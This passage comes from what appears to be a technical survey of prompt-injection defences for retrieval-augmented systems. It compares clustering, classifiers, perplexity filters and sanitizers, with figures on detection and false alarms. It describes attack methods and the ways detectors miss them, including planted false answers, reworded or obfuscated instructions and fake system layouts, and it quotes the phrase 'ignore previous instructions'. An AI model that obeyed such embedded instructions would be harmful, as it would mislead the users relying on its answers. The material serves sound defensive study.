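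Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG took about twice as long to respond as an ordinary system, and RobustRAG 11 to 12 times as long. The RobustRAG figure was far above its designers' own, perhaps because the designers' setup handled the separate answers more efficiently. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy results for RobustRAG were also less favourable than the designers'. With GPT-4o and no attack, RobustRAG reduced the share of correct answers from 76–82% to 45–56%.

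A lower attack success rate doesn't mean that the user gets a correct answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) questions what this rate measures once a defence is in place, and proposes saving matched answers to each question so that evaluators can also find errors the defence causes. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, for example, when one of five passages was false, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 27% of the Natural Questions queries and the correct answer to 51%, so at least 22% of its answers were neither.

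### Later methods

Several later defences also look for groups of similar documents. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the documents before retrieval and drops those too close to the centre of a cluster. GuardRAG works on the retrieved documents. It fetches ten instead of five, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest. It then scores each group of at least three documents by its relevance to the question, its size and the similarity of its members, and deletes the group with the highest score.

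Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on three datasets with six models, including GPT-5, planting five false documents per question. Attacks succeeded 1% to 16% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the attack. The filter wrongly removed up to 10% of the legitimate documents. GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three passages, so an instruction embedded in only one or two passages gets through unless they are grouped with legitimate ones and the whole group is deleted.

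Grouping can also penalize pages that honestly agree. If several newspapers print the same agency report with small changes, their pages are relevant, numerous and very similar, which GuardRAG scores as suspicious. It limits how loosely it forms groups to try to prevent such mistakes. An attacker can also vary the wording of planted pages. When Zhou and colleagues tried this against TrustRAG with Mistral, the attack success rate was between 1% and 9%, but they used both of TrustRAG's stages, so the result doesn't show how well clustering works alone.

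In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) change the retriever so that planted documents are less likely to reach the top k results. One of their two methods divides documents into parts to dilute the effect of the planted text. They report that the methods lower attack success rates across four retrievers without changing the model that writes the answer.

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG first has the model answer from each passage alone. A second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system selects the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. The main model writes the final answer from the full text of that set, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords.

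Shen and colleagues prove that this selection will very likely exclude every malicious passage if there are enough passages, at most a fifth are malicious and the contradiction checker makes few errors. The last condition may not hold under attack. The checker they used was about 91% accurate on an ordinary test and 70% on one with deliberately difficult examples.

The proof also assumes that a malicious passage produces an answer that contradicts the honest ones. F meets this condition, because "free" contradicts "12 euros". But a passage with an instruction to add a link at the end of the answer would leave the price correct. The checker might find no contradiction, and the passage would then enter the final prompt with its instruction intact.

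## Detecting instructions: keyword rules, perplexity and trained classifiers

The methods in the last section compare sources and passages with each other but don't check whether a sentence tells an AI system what to do, so F can pass them all. A detector makes that check by scoring a piece of text and flagging it if the score is above a threshold.

The operator decides what happens to flagged text. The system can drop the chunk, which does little harm if other passages answer the question. It can drop the whole page, which is safer when an attacker controls all of it but also loses any useful information there, such as a museum's ticket price. It can also keep the text and warn the user. An agent can stop and ask a person what to do.

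Lowering the threshold makes a detector flag more embedded instructions but also more harmless text. Its detection rate (the share of embedded instructions it flags) therefore means little without its false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

### Keyword rules

A keyword filter searches for phrases typical of embedded instructions, counts the matches, and usually flags any text with at least one. The search is fast because the Aho–Corasick algorithm can look for thousands of phrases in a single pass through the text. Khodayari and colleagues chose this method for their census because perplexity filters and trained classifiers required too much computation to run on more than a billion pages.

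Swapping other verbs and nouns into known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", produced 3,963 variants. These matched 31,206 times, and 15,387 of the matches (49%) were real embedded instructions. The others were in places such as tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection.

A smaller share of a RAG system's matches would probably be real. Nearly all the matches from Censys and Shodan were real, but only 12,075 of the 27,860 from Common Crawl (43%) were. Those 12,075 include 5,408 instructions in HTTP headers, which a RAG system's filter normally doesn't receive. Without the headers, about 30% of the Common Crawl matches were real.

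The researchers examined the 1,000 characters around each match and the HTML element that contained it to decide whether the phrase worked as an instruction to a model or the page was only quoting or describing one. A program can check whether a phrase is inside a code example, but it can't answer the broader question by matching words.

Keyword filters also miss instructions that use other words. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a small set of patterns meant to detect instruction overrides, system prompt extraction, role-play and encoded text. The patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks. They raised no false alarms on ordinary prompts, but flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts, mostly about security or AI, that were chosen because they resembled attacks. The test used prompts rather than web pages, and Shire and Kim intended the patterns as a minimal baseline, not a serious defence.

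Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) got much better results with keywords and patterns in *Self-Study Reconsidered*. They studied models that read documents and write questions and answers for training other models. Filtering out instruction-like passages reduced the rate at which the models followed planted instructions from 88% to 13%, and kept nearly all the clean text. The difference between the two studies' results probably depends largely on how closely the patterns matched the planted text, so neither figure predicts how a given list will perform on the open web.

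A rule can also look for grammar instead of particular words. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a program that labels a text as an injection if it contains more than one imperative verb. The program was for citizens' political opinions, which are often demands. "Stop illegal immigration and start protecting citizens", one of the paper's examples of an imperative, contains two such verbs and would count as an injection, as would almost any recipe.

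### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens in a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity, its inverse, is 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity would be 10,000.

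A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold the operator sets using harmless text. It can catch strings produced by an automated search, such as the fragments that Chang and colleagues used to get planted text retrieved. These strings often read like gibberish because the search chooses tokens for their effect on the embedding. F is ordinary English and would score about the same as the rest of the museum's page, so a filter strict enough to flag F would also flag much of the page.

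The filter can also miss gibberish if it scores too much text at once. Suppose a chunk has 490 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and a 10-token string with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole chunk is only about 22.6, but a 20-token window containing the string and 10 ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 447. The filter should therefore score short overlapping windows, although harmless part numbers, tables of opening hours and foreign names also score high in short windows.

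Perplexity filters were among the first defences researchers tried. Jain and colleagues tested one in 2023, along with paraphrasing, and found, according to Shire and Kim, that no single approach gave robust protection against every type of attack. Researchers still compare newer detectors with perplexity filters. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, uses one as a baseline and sets each detector's threshold so that it flags at most one of 100 harmless queries. That sample gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate, since a detector that flags one query in 100 could have an actual rate of about 5%.

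The perplexity filter that Chang and colleagues tested failed against an adaptive attack, so perplexity can at best supplement a detector that can recognize fluent instructions.

### Trained classifiers

Trained classifiers learn from examples labelled as harmless or as containing an injection. Most are small language models with an added output that gives a score between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5. They can recognize instructions whose exact wording isn't on a keyword list, but their performance depends heavily on their training data.

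Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the broadest recent independent comparison. It covered 15 detectors, including PIGuard, which was designed to reduce false alarms, and two versions of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2.

Liu tested the detectors on text that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. He collected harmless examples by replaying the correct tool calls from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attacks. He then planted instructions in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers with instructions inserted.

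The table's two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. "Ordinary text" means passages of 80 to 220 words from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages. The last three columns show how many attacks each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text in the same benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
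|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.1% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.3% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. It gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a message that said only that a password had been updated. A system that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged something would have failed 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

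The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA examples. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with a new one, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu searched the parts of its training data that contained such attacks and found no text copied from any of the three benchmarks.

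This is a problem for RAG, because retrieved web passages probably resemble BIPIA's emails and programming answers more than database records. Apart from PIGuard, the six detectors in the table caught at most 38% of the BIPIA attacks. An operator who chose the detector that scored best on the agent benchmarks might therefore get much less protection on web pages.

Detection rates also depend on the type of instruction. BIPIA has a category for instructions that, like F, change how a model answers the user's own question. The detector Sheltron caught 87% of these. A general language model was given the user's request and asked whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something else. It caught only 1% of these instructions, although it caught more than half of the attacks on the agent benchmarks. The question was about actions and tasks, which may be why the model missed changes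 to the answer.

Liu did not test commercial detectors offered through an API, because they are closed. An operator who relies on a cloud provider's filter can still evaluate it by sending it harmless passages and test instructions from the system's own collection.

### Results on web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on web pages. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser. They extended the company's earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, mostly with instructions found on real pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the instructions unchanged, rewrote the private details around them and made a clean copy of each page for comparison.

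They also trained a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on part of this collection and compared it with general language models prompted to look for injections. The results below are for 9,175 pairs of pages in Markdown. The detection rates are derived from the published accuracy figures.

| Detector | Harmless pages flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 7.4% | about 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.1% | about 97% |
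| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | about 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8% | about 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.7% | about 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | about 16% |

Even the strongest general models either flagged many harmless pages or missed many attacks. With a stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 84% of attacks in Markdown pages and flagged 0.9% of harmless ones. On HTML, it caught about 97% of attacks and flagged 0.8% of harmless pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

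These are the developers' own results, and BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of being trained on pages from the same collection as the test. An independent test on other pages could give quite different figures, as PIGuard's results show. The clean pages are copies of pages that had carried injections, so they may not be typical of what a search engine returns.

Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an embedded instruction, it had correctly flagged that page when asked only to look for injections. A model that can recognize an attack may therefore still follow it while doing another task, which is a reason to run detection as a separate step.

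### Long pages

A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once, from 512 to 2,048 tokens for the detectors in Liu's comparison. Many of them discard any text past their limit. If F came after that point on the museum's page, such a detector would never process it.

A classifier can instead scan the page in windows and use the highest window score for the whole page. Prompt Guard 2 and BrowseSafe-Guard both do this with 512-token windows. An instruction then counts equally wherever it is, and harmless text elsewhere on the page doesn't dilute its score.

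Checking a page in separate windows gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless windows, independently of each other, it would flag 18% of harmless pages with 20 windows. The real rate would usually be lower, because windows from the same page are similar and errors tend to cluster. Even so, a false positive rate measured on short passages can greatly understate the rate for whole pages.

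*LongPIBench* (2026) reports very high false-positive rates on long documents. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% of harmless documents in a CV screening test, 73% in code review, 75% in paper review and 95% in email summarization. DataSentinel, a language model trained against attacks adapted to it, flagged 54% to 100% in the same four tests. Some other detectors flagged every harmless document, and some missed every attack.

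These figures for Prompt Guard 2 are far above the 0% to 0.6% that Liu measured on tool outputs. The number of windows may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it if Liu's rate also held for each window of these documents. The documents' content and format probably matter too. A detector that flags 95% of harmless emails is useless as an automatic filter, so operators should test a detector on documents of the length and type that their system will scan.

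### Recipes, manuals and articles about security

Many useful web pages are full of instructions meant for people, such as "preheat the oven" in a recipe or "unplug the machine" in a manual. These sentences have the same grammar as commands to a model.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example of a false positive from its sanitizer, DataFilter. A user asked an assistant to add the ingredients of a chocolate chip cookie recipe to a shopping list. The document contained no attack, but DataFilter deleted harmless baking instructions from it. That might not matter for a shopping list, but somebody who wanted to bake the cookies would get an answer without those instructions.

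Liu found that markup in software documentation was often a bigger cause of false alarms than commands. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, which explain how to install and use software, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. Most of the flagged passages were full of HTML tables, badges and links. A pipeline that converts pages to plain text before running such a classifier may therefore avoid many false alarms, provided it has already dealt with the hidden elements.

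Pages about prompt injection are harder to classify because they quote the phrases that detectors look for. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector can appear strong if its test contains only attacks and ordinary text. It cites NotInject, a benchmark of harmless texts that contain trigger words, as a way to reveal this weakness.

Shire and Kim found the same weakness in classifiers they trained. Their best one made few errors on a standard test and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public collections. It also flagged 48% of a second set, which they wrote to resemble attacks and which included harmless commands.

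A higher threshold wouldn't solve this. In one training run, the classifier confidently misjudged 32% of these harmless prompts, scoring them 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, but none let any of their classifiers perform well on the standard test while flagging fewer than 10% of the prompts from public collections.

They also added difficult harmless examples to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but many remained on prompts from public collections. An operator who retrains a detector on its past mistakes should check it on new pages from other sources, because the improvement may apply only to text that resembles the added examples.

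### Altered spelling and wording

Attackers can alter the spelling of an instruction by replacing letters with digits or look-alikes, or by inserting zero-width characters. In tests by Shire and Kim, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of ordinary attacks and 32% of attacks with altered spelling, while ProtectAI v2 caught 86% and 91%. The two sets contained different attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spelling, but it suggests the effect was modest for both detectors. Removing zero-width characters and converting look-alikes to ordinary letters before detection should reduce the effect further.

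New wording can make attacks even harder to detect. Shire and Kim had a language model write attacks in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. Prompt Guard 2's F1 score, which combines its detection rate with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.54 to 0.19. If Prompt Guard 2 raised few false alarms, it caught only about a tenth of the attacks. A classifier that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 99% of the medical, legal and financial attacks but only 44% of those about programming.

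Chen and colleagues found that page format affected the detection of some attacks more than others. Converting pages from HTML to Markdown lowered the detection rate by only 4 percentage points for attacks that openly told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for attacks that assigned the model a role, claimed that a tool was available or tried to change the model's preferences. Both formats contained the full instruction, so the drop came from how the detectors judged its layout or the text around it.

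None of these tests let the attacker see the detector's response and try again, and a persistent attacker can do better.

### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if embedded instructions are rare. The census found 9,676 affected pages among 1.2 billion URLs in Common Crawl. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

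- It correctly flags 0.9 × 9,676, or about 8,700 pages.
- It wrongly flags 0.001 × 1.2 billion, or about 1.2 million pages.
- The share of its alarms that are real is 8,700 ÷ 1,208,700, or about 0.7%.

At this rate, a detector could wrongly flag only about seven harmless pages in a million if half its alarms are to be real. None of the tests above is large enough to show that any detector is that accurate.

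The share of alarms that are real depends much more on how common attacks are than on whether the detector catches 80% or 90% of them. The next table holds the detection rate at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| Pages with an embedded instruction | Real alarms at a 0.1% false positive rate | Real alarms at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million (census) | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.9% |
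| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 48% |

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does with flagged pages. If a person has to review them and only 0.7% contain attacks, the reviewer will read about 140 pages to find one attack. If the system simply drops flagged pages, the operator loses 0.1% of the collection, which may be acceptable. A live assistant that reads ten pages for each answer would wrongly lose at least one of them in about 1% of answers, or about 10% if the false positive rate were 1% instead of 0.1%.

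False alarms affect some subjects more than others. They could remove most of the useful sources for a user who asks how prompt injection works, while a user asking about a museum may never notice them.

Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard with an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the detector flagged a page, the system replaced the page with a notice and let the agent continue. Without attacks, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%. On attacked pages, it reduced the success rate of the original injected instructions from 4.0% to 1.4%. If most pages are clean, this detector would spoil far more tasks than it protected. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that can spend money, because one successful attack may do more harm than many failed tasks, but it is harder to justify for an assistant that only looks up ticket prices.

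The odds in a live system may differ greatly from those in the census. The census rate is a lower bound, and attackers aim their pages at particular questions. A system that answers programming questions may retrieve a single page written for coding agents many times a day. But a system that reads only a company's own manuals may encounter almost no attacks, so nearly all its alarms would be false.

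Over about a year of real use, the classifier in Perplexity's browser agent flagged roughly 603,000 pages, and a keyword search added a sample of others. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had three language models judge the remaining 1.09 million pages, and the models confirmed an injection in 58,036, or 5.3%. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been real by the models' judgment. That is much better than 0.7%, but most of the alarms would still have been false. The paper doesn't give the total number of pages the agent read, so we can't tell from these figures how common attacks were.

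An operator can estimate how often a system's alarms are correct by reviewing a random sample of them. Measuring a very low false positive rate takes more work, because a detector would have to process about 3,000 randomly chosen harmless pages without an alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 0.1%.

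## Deleting the suspicious sentences

When a detector flags the museum's page, a sanitizer can delete F and keep the ticket price, which dropping the page would lose.

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50-page financial report with one injected sentence. Rejecting the report stops the attack but also deprives the user of the legitimate content. Rejecting whole documents would also let anyone who can comment on a page remove that page from an assistant's answers.

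*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on AgentDojo. Under attack, agents with no defence completed 64% of their users' tasks. With a ProtectAI classifier they completed only 30%, partly because the classifier also flagged 28% of clean tool results. With a sanitizer based on GPT-4.1 they completed 72%.

Deletion makes the most sense when someone other than the page's author added the instruction. But site operators placed most of the instructions in the census, and an operator who tries to mislead AI systems in one sentence may do so in others. A pipeline could therefore delete a suspicious sentence from a comment section, but drop the whole page when the sentence is in the main text and other pages answer the question.

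### Asking a language model to find the instruction

PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model, with no special training, to clean each text before the main model receives it:

1. A program gives the text to the first model and asks whether it contains an injected instruction. The model can use the user's task to judge what is out of place.
2. If the answer is yes, the model copies out the injected text.
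3. The program searches the original for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them. This fuzzy matching is necessary because the model's copy often has different spacing or punctuation.
4. The program deletes the match and passes on the rest.

The first model can only cause text to be deleted from the page, not added. But if it changes a word while copying, the search may find nothing and leave the instruction in place. The search can also delete too much if the model copies out two separate instructions as one piece, because the match could include all the legitimate text between them.

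Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on GPT-4.1 agents, using 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They tried four ways of presenting each malicious instruction and counted the attack as successful if any of the four worked.

| Model used to clean the text | Clean results flagged | Injected results missed | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
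| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

AgentDojo is public, so the models may have memorized it. Shi and colleagues counter that PromptArmor still works with GPT-3.5, which came out before the benchmark, and that a memorization test on GPT-4.1 found no sign of it. But GPT-3.5's results are much weaker. In further tests with Qwen3 models, larger models generally did better, and simpler prompts made the defence ineffective. An operator therefore can't assume that a small, cheap model will perform as well as GPT-4.1.

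### Scoring each sentence

Datta and colleagues designed SONAR, which relies on natural-language inference (NLI) rather than a text-generating model. An NLI model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The NLI model in the main tests has only 184 million parameters.

SONAR splits the retrieved text into sentences and compares each one with a trusted instruction, such as the user's question. It calculates two numbers:

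- a is the probability that the trusted instruction implies the sentence, minus the probability that it contradicts it.
- c is the probability that the sentence contradicts the trusted instruction.

A factual sentence should score near zero on both, because a question about tickets neither implies nor contradicts the opening hours. An injected command should have a negative a and a high c.

SONAR then converts each number to a z-score, which is its distance from the text's average in standard deviations. The suspicion score is:

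q = z(c) + z(−a)

A sentence becomes a "seed" if its q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the text's average q. Using each text's own average allows for differences in style between, say, a technical manual and a news story.

Suppose a visitor asks about the ticket price, and the museum's text has five sentences: two on its history, one on opening hours, one on the price, and F last. The scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

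| Sentence | a | c | z(−a) | z(c) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four ordinary sentences | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| F | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The average q is 0 and its standard deviation is 2, so the threshold is 1.5 × 2 = 3. F scores 4 and becomes the seed.

SONAR next checks whether the neighbouring sentences belong to the same attack. It adds a neighbour to the block if its score a is at least half a standard deviation below average. Here the average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the limit is −0.2. The price sentence scores 0, so SONAR keeps it.

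Finally, SONAR looks for nearby sentences that support the seed, such as a line announcing the result of the injected task. It links neighbouring sentences if they are more likely to imply each other than to contradict each other, and the difference in probability meets a threshold that is never below 0.05. "Tickets cost 12 euros" doesn't support F's claim that entry is free, so SONAR deletes only F.

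A real NLI model might not give F such extreme scores, because F supplies a false answer to the visitor's question rather than opposing it. Datta and colleagues recognise this problem and add a second test, which uses the NLI model to score whether the sentence is an instruction or command. A score of 0.5 or more makes the sentence a seed regardless of q. This test would probably catch F, but it could also catch "Please book in advance".

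That matters because the published algorithm's block runs from the first seed to the last. If "Please book in advance" were the first sentence on the museum's page and F the last, SONAR would delete everything in between, including the price.

### What SONAR removes from clean text

If no sentence exceeds the threshold, SONAR marks the one with the highest score for deletion, in case a subtle attack has escaped the other tests. If it has marked every sentence, which happened in less than 6.2% of the tested prompts, it keeps the least suspicious one so that the main model still receives some text. In a RAG system with several other passages, the operator would do better to drop the whole chunk, since the remaining sentence may be part of the attack.

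Datta and colleagues ran their main test on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday tasks for language models, using the 208 tasks that come with outside text. Across five models and four kinds of attack, the injected instruction succeeded in 33% to 98% of trials without a defence and in at most 2.4% with SONAR. On BIPIA's emails, questions and abstracts, SONAR reduced the success rate from 27–32.5% to at most 2%. It did worse on BIPIA's programming tasks, where 15% of attacks still succeeded, down from 83%. SONAR relies on text being divided into sentences, and program code often has none, so it can also delete too much of a page of software documentation.

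On clean AlpacaFarm text, SONAR lowered the models' task scores by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, or about 4 on average. Datta and colleagues consider this a small loss for deleting one sentence. But the score measures whether an answer addresses the task and, by design, excludes most questions of factual accuracy. If SONAR deleted the museum's price and the assistant guessed another, the answer could still score well.

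The clean texts also averaged only 2.2 sentences. Among three or fewer sentences, none can score more than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations above the average, so none can reach 1.5. With so few sentences, SONAR has to rely on its command test or on deleting the highest-scoring sentence. This may help explain why changing the threshold made no difference on AlpacaFarm, a result that Datta and colleagues attribute to a wide gap between harmless and injected sentences. A long web page is a harder test, because the threshold then decides what counts as an outlier.

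SONAR added 0.04 seconds on clean texts and up to 0.33 seconds on attacked ones, which averaged 3 to 10 sentences. This delay grows with the number of sentences, though a graphics processor can score many sentences at once.

### Letting a model follow the instruction

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to sanitize long texts, where an injected instruction may be one sentence among thousands of words. It tells a small open model to follow any instructions in the text, then finds the words that most influenced the model's response.

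It does this by measuring the model's attention to each token. A model has many layers, each with several attention "heads", and each head gives every earlier token a weight. If the model follows an instruction in the text, the tokens of that instruction should have high weights. The method has five steps:

1. The model reads the text and generates one token of its response.
2. For each token in the text, a program averages the weights from the heads in each layer, then takes the highest of these averages.
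3. The program smooths the results along the text and finds the peaks.
4. It groups peaks that are less than 10 tokens apart, because an instruction usually consists of neighbouring words.
5. It takes the group with the highest weight and deletes its tokens if that weight is above 0.01.

The program repeats the process up to five times, in case the page contains several instructions.

Taking the highest layer average in step 2 keeps the other layers from diluting a strong signal. Suppose one of 32 layers gives a token an average weight of 0.032 and the rest give it almost none. The average over all layers would be about 0.001, well below the threshold, while the highest layer average would be 0.032.

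The developers argue that this puts an attacker in a dilemma, because an instruction that works better on models should also attract more attention and be easier to find.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six tasks from LongBench, a benchmark with texts of several thousand tokens. They inserted instructions at random positions, using an attack that combines several known tricks for getting models to follow them. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, the attack success rate was 27% to 97% without a defence and 0% to 1% with PISanitizer. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed the instructions in at most 13% of runs on five of the tasks, but in 68% on code completion. With PISanitizer, it did not follow them in any run.

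On clean texts, PISanitizer deleted less than one token on average, and the scores on all six tasks stayed the same. On attacked texts, it deleted about 90% of the attack's tokens, and the remaining fragments rarely made the model follow the injected instructions. About 80% of the tokens it deleted belonged to the attack. Code completion was more sensitive than the other tasks to mistaken deletions, and its score recovered only to 0.37, compared with 0.42 on clean code.

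Cleaning a text took about 1.8 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. The operator needs a model with accessible attention weights, but it can be a small open model even if a closed one writes the answers.

PISanitizer also doesn't need to know the user's question, so an operator can clean pages once, before indexing them. SONAR and PromptArmor work best with the question, which isn't available until the user asks it. SONAR can use the system prompt instead, but that gives it less to compare each sentence with.

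### Training a model to clean text

DataFilter, the sanitizer that deleted baking steps from a cookie recipe, uses a language model trained to write out the input without its injected instructions. CommandSans uses a model trained to tag the parts to delete. Both can remove legitimate sentences, but DataFilter can also reword them because its model writes out the whole text.

Longer texts also take longer to write out. Datta and colleagues measured about 0.6 seconds for DataFilter on short AlpacaFarm texts. Geng and colleagues found that on long documents, DataFilter increased the average time to an answer from 9.6 to 15.9 seconds, even without an attack.

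In the same tests, DataFilter also removed a lot of legitimate information. In one task, the model had to identify which of 30 paragraphs matched a summary. It always succeeded on the original text but only 33% of the time after DataFilter cleaned it. On questions that draw on several documents, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.48. Geng and colleagues note that DataFilter was designed mainly for agents with fairly short inputs, and suggest that it doesn't generalize well to long ones. On clean AlpacaFarm texts, DataFilter lowered the task score by only 1.4 points.

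### How the methods do in other researchers' tests

All three developers report near-perfect headline results, but each chose its own tests. The table shows attack success rates from the SONAR and PISanitizer papers, which compare several sanitizers. The ranges cover different attacks in the first row and different tasks in the others.

| Test | No defence | PromptArmor | DataFilter | SONAR | PISanitizer |
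|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, by Datta and colleagues | 66–87% | 13–58% | 2–11% | 0–1% | not tested |
| BIPIA, by Datta and colleagues | 27–83% | 19–79% | 12–41% | 0–15% | not tested |
| LongBench, by Geng and colleagues | 27–97% | 24–75% | 0–30% | not tested | 0–1% |

Other researchers' results for PromptArmor differ sharply from those its developers reported. Datta and colleagues cleaned the text with an 8-billion-parameter model, which may explain much of the gap in their tests. Model size doesn't explain the gap on LongBench, where Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o, the same model that had kept the attack success rate below 1% on AgentDojo. One likely reason is that LongBench's texts are much longer. Another is that Geng and colleagues found no public code for PromptArmor and wrote their own version, so a difference in the prompt could also have weakened it.

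The two teams also counted success differently. In the LongBench results, an attack counted as successful only if the answer began with the attacker's text. Datta and colleagues counted compliance anywhere in the answer, and argue that the narrower rule can miss attacks in which the model answers the user first and then obeys the attacker.

In each test, the testing team's own sanitizer performed best. That doesn't make the results wrong, but none of these studies compared SONAR with PISanitizer directly.

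### Three sanitizers and 17 kinds of instruction

Alimaskina and colleagues compared three sanitizers developed by others: the keyword and pattern filter already described, PromptArmor, and ProtectAI's classifier. They applied the filter and the classifier to sentences and paragraphs separately and deleted only the segments that each one flagged, a method that turns an ordinary detector into a sanitizer.

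They used 512 chunks from each of three collections: one research paper, a set of medical records and a set of papers on language processing. They inserted an instruction in the middle of each chunk, and a model then wrote a question about the chunk and answered it. The 17 kinds of instruction varied in four ways:

- Five differed in how strictly they demanded a fixed phrase, from a mild preference to an order to answer with nothing else.
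- Four made different demands, such as a refusal or an answer in a particular data format.
- Three conflicted with the user's task, for example by forbidding summaries.
- Five put the same order in different layouts, from a single line to an entry in a list of frequently asked questions.

The table gives averages over all 17 kinds and six models, which ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Sanitizer | Instruction followed | Range across models | Clean text kept |
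|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 70.5–94.2% | 100% |
| Keywords and patterns | 12.6% | 5.8–18.1% | 100.0% |
| Classifier on each segment | 22.0% | 18.8–25.1% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 42.5–87.1% | 98.4% |

The keyword filter often stopped plain instructions completely. Most of its failures involved fake system messages and question-and-answer layouts, which spread an instruction over several lines that didn't all match its patterns. Some instructions that conflicted with the user's task also got through. The classifier had similar trouble with question-and-answer layouts, and it often missed instructions to include a phrase in an otherwise normal answer. It also deleted 7% of the clean text, probably because it misclassified technical passages as attacks.

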